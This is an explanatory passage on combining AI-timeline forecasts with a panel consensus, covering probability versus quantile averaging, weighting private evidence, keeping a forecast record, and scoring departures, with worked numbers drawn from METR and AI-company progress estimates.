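People often combine timelines by averaging their median years. Suppose one panel member's distribution is a bell curve centred on the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of two years, and another's is centred on the start of 2040 with a standard deviation of six. The two distributions put the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 at 69% and 7%, which average 38%. Their medians average to the start of 2035. Averaging all their other percentiles in the same way produces a bell curve centred on the start of 2035 with a standard deviation of four years, which puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 at only 16%.

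Statisticians call the two methods averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. Both give a mean date of 2035 here, but averaging probabilities puts the median in mid-2032. Wang and colleagues explain that averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution because it leaves out the members' disagreement about the centre. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows, in an example with two bell curves, that averaging probabilities keeps both peaks, while averaging quantiles gives a single peak between them and thinner tails.

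Neither averaging probabilities nor averaging quantiles is always better. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* argues that averaging quantiles can give the better forecast even when the average of the probabilities is already overconfident. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) argues that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters gives a distribution that is too wide, and proposes a method between the two. But *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested quantile averages on 49 studies of expert judgment and, in 28 of them, rejected at the 5% level the hypothesis that the average was statistically accurate.

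Averaging quantiles makes sense when the members share a view and differ only by small random errors. But people who expect the automated coder in 2030 usually disagree with those who expect it in 2040 about what AI still lacks, and evidence for either view is not evidence for 2035. So the forecaster should average probabilities and accept a distribution that may be somewhat too wide.

Averaging probabilities is also simpler. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the average for one outcome depends only on the probabilities that the forecasters gave to that outcome, so she could calculate 44% for 2030 before thinking about 2040. Logarithmic pooling, the main alternative, doesn't allow this because it multiplies the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, takes a root and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

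### With knowledge of unreleased systems

Now suppose the forecaster works at an AI company and has used its unreleased models. He also says 60%, and the panel is again at 40%.

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest how much knowledge of unreleased models adds. Including them raised the estimated pace of improvement only from the company's published 1.7 times the earlier rate to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of those models finished training between July and October, and that the 95% confidence interval for the pace is 1.5 to 2.8. The increase is therefore much smaller than the estimate's margin of error.

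He starts by setting aside everything the panel can read, including the company's own published estimates, which leaves only his experience of the unreleased models. If he thinks he would be twice as likely to see models this good if the automated coder arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't, his odds are 80:60, compared with the panel's 40:60, and his forecast is 57%. That is equivalent to a w of 0.86. If he has seen only somewhat better test scores, a factor of 1.2 seems more reasonable, and his forecast is 44%.

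He should be wary of the larger factor. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even researchers at METR and Anthropic, who had much better access than he does, were very uncertain about the evidence Anthropic redacted, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

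His λ should be zero because the factor of two already accounts for the rise he expects in the panel when the company releases the models. Suppose the release comes next quarter and takes the panel from 40% to 50%. Its odds have gone up by a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of 2/1.5 = 1.33 from his evidence still to apply. Multiplying the new odds of 50:50 by 1.33 gives 57%, the same forecast as before. If he multiplied by two again, he would get 67%.

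### With the same public chart as everyone else

Another forecaster reaches 60% by extrapolating METR's chart of time horizons, which most of the panel's members also use. If the correlation between his errors and the panel's is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.77, his estimate gets no weight. At best he is one more member as good as the other 20, so his w is 1/21 and his combined forecast is 41%.

He also has especially little reason to use a positive λ, because the members share their main piece of evidence. If the newest point on the chart is too high by chance, it has raised all 20 members' forecasts, and averaging them doesn't remove the error. A λ of −0.25 would be reasonable, so his forecast should be between 38.5% and 41%.

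To give his own estimate more weight, he needs evidence that doesn't come from the chart, such as the data from inside OpenAI and Google that Naam uses. If he lowers his estimate to 30% because of that data, and thinks a w of 0.32 is now justified, he would publish 37%, departing from the panel in the opposite direction. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while METR's November report covers only Anthropic. Naam and the report could both be right about the companies they cover, and only one company has to reach the milestone.

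### The record to keep

The three forecasters started with the same 60% and ended between 38.5% and 57%. A record of only the final figures wouldn't show why they differed. The table shows what the first forecaster should write down.

| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Event | Automated coder at any AI company by 31 December 2030; a pause doesn't excuse a miss |
| Own estimate, before looking | 60%, with the date and a list of the evidence |
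| Consensus | 30% published last quarter, 34% recomputed, 40% now |
| λ and the reason | 0, because the members share most of their sources |
| w and the reason | 0.2, because two items on her list are not public |
| Forecast | 44% |
| What would change λ | A change of members, or past revisions that clearly continued or reversed |
| What would change w | Learning that the panel already knew one of the two items, or her score on shorter questions |
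| What would change her own estimate | METR's next estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

She can make the last entry more specific by writing, for example, that her own estimate will fall to 50% if METR's next figure is below 1.5 times the old pace, rise to 70% if it is above 2.5 times, and otherwise stay at 60%. If she thinks each extreme has a 25% chance, the average is 60%, which matches today's estimate. If the average came out at 65%, she would have to change either the plan or today's estimate.

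People often misremember or misdescribe their own views if they don't write them down. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking their numbers and thinking harder, they wrote that they were close to Lifland on both the automated coder and the more advanced AI that follows it. They added that their views weren't very stable.

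### Scoring departures on shorter questions

The 44% can't be scored until the end of 2030 unless the automated coder arrives first. Redwood Research had a similar complaint about Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI, and wished the company had also predicted intermediate steps. The forecaster can choose questions that resolve within three to twelve months about things that bear on the milestone, such as METR's next time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and the share of work tasks that people do with AI.

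The questions need precise wording. The State of AI Report graded its ten predictions for the past year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, according to Lee. It also has a useful rule that a prediction with several conditions must be graded on all of them.

Todd's forecasts are an example of such a record. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 23% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025, so he was right to depart upward but should have gone much further. He also forecast that AI would do six-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, when most people expected three hours. If the actual figure is five hours, two-thirds of his departure will have been justified.

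To find the best w over many questions, she compares each gap, her own estimate minus the base, with what happened:

w = sum of [gap × (outcome − base)] ÷ sum of [gap²]

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) derives essentially this formula for departures from a historical frequency, and it works equally well for departures from a panel. In this example λ is zero, so the base is the panel's figure.

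| Panel | Own estimate | Gap | Outcome | Gap × (outcome − panel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | +0.2 | Yes | +0.12 |
| 70% | 50% | −0.2 | Yes | −0.06 |
| 20% | 40% | +0.2 | No | −0.04 |
| 55% | 75% | +0.2 | Yes | +0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | −0.2 | No | +0.06 |

The last column adds up to 0.17 and the squared gaps add up to 0.20, so the best w is 0.85. But its standard error is about 1, so she can learn almost nothing about w from five questions. If the last column's sum stays negative over many questions, MacKay's advice is to forecast the baseline.

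She needs about 500 independent yes/no questions with gaps of 20 points to tell a w of 0.32 from 0.10. With numerical questions and the typical errors of 13 and 10 assumed earlier, she needs only about 35 if the error correlation is 0.3 and 95 if it is 0.7.

She should score her own estimate as well as the forecast she published. Telling 44% forecasts from 40% forecasts by their average Brier scores would take around 2,400 questions, even if the true probability were 44% every time. MacKay calculates that someone whose probabilities are always ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating someone who always gives the true probabilities over 100 questions. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates such contests and finds that 100 questions can fail to show a significant difference more than half the time.

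Before she has enough questions, she can let the results move w a little. If she starts at 0.2 and thinks she could easily be wrong by 0.1, she should give the estimate from 40 yes/no questions only about 6% of the weight, and the estimate from 40 numerical questions between a quarter and a half.

To estimate λ, she needs the panel's revisions to the same questions. Distinguishing a λ of 0.3 or −0.25 from zero takes about 65 to 75 pairs of successive revisions. A panel that answers 40 questions four times in a year produces 80 pairs, but if one new AI model moves five answers at once, only about 16 are independent and the test takes about five years. She should include questions about regulation, chip supply and public opinion alongside test scores, because answers on different subjects are less likely to move together.

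### Mistakes and how to spot them

The easiest mistake to make after a dramatic report is to count the same news twice. As Zvi points out, Anthropic had already published an estimate that its progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report, and an estimate of 1.7 followed. A forecaster who had followed both should have treated METR's 1.9 as a small change. The main news was that an outsider had now checked the speedup. She is counting twice if her record lists the same report both as a reason for λ and as evidence for her own estimate. Over many questions, the mistake shows up as forecasts that are too high after the panel rises and too low after it falls.

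She can spot anchoring on last quarter's number when her published forecast doesn't match the other entries in her record. Last quarter she would have published 36%. If she now publishes 39%, the record also contains a 40% panel and a 60% estimate, and at λ = 0 no w between 0 and 1 gives 39%. She should look for the reason she chose 39%, and if it is only that 44% felt like a big jump, she should publish 44%.

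Comparing different milestones can make a disagreement look larger or smaller than it is. In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A reader who compares one group's forecast for the first milestone with another group's forecast for the second may see a dispute where there is none. Zvi lists even more events that people mean by "timelines", from AI companies no longer needing human researchers to human extinction. Writing both forecasts as the chance of the same event by the same date, under the same conditions, shows whether they disagree. For example, if the forecaster's 60% assumed no pause, a 20% chance of a pause that rules out the milestone by 2030 lowers her estimate to 48% and her forecast from 44% to 42%.

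Forecasters find it harder to admit that they departed from a consensus to be noticed. MacKay describes football prediction contests in his university department, where people close behind the leader near the end had a reason to replace their real probabilities with bolder ones. After the department switched to a logarithmic score, some gave one result a probability of 1 and finished with a score of minus infinity. Bold forecasts sometimes win. MacKay won the 2010 contest by 0.002, when he thinks about 0.02 would be needed to show skill, and the runner-up had been submitting probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 100 questions and found that the winner is often not among the most accurate forecasters.

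A forecaster who wants attention will tend to publish figures further from the panel than her own λ and w imply, such as 55% when they imply 44%. She can check whether she does this more often in her public forecasts than in her private ones.
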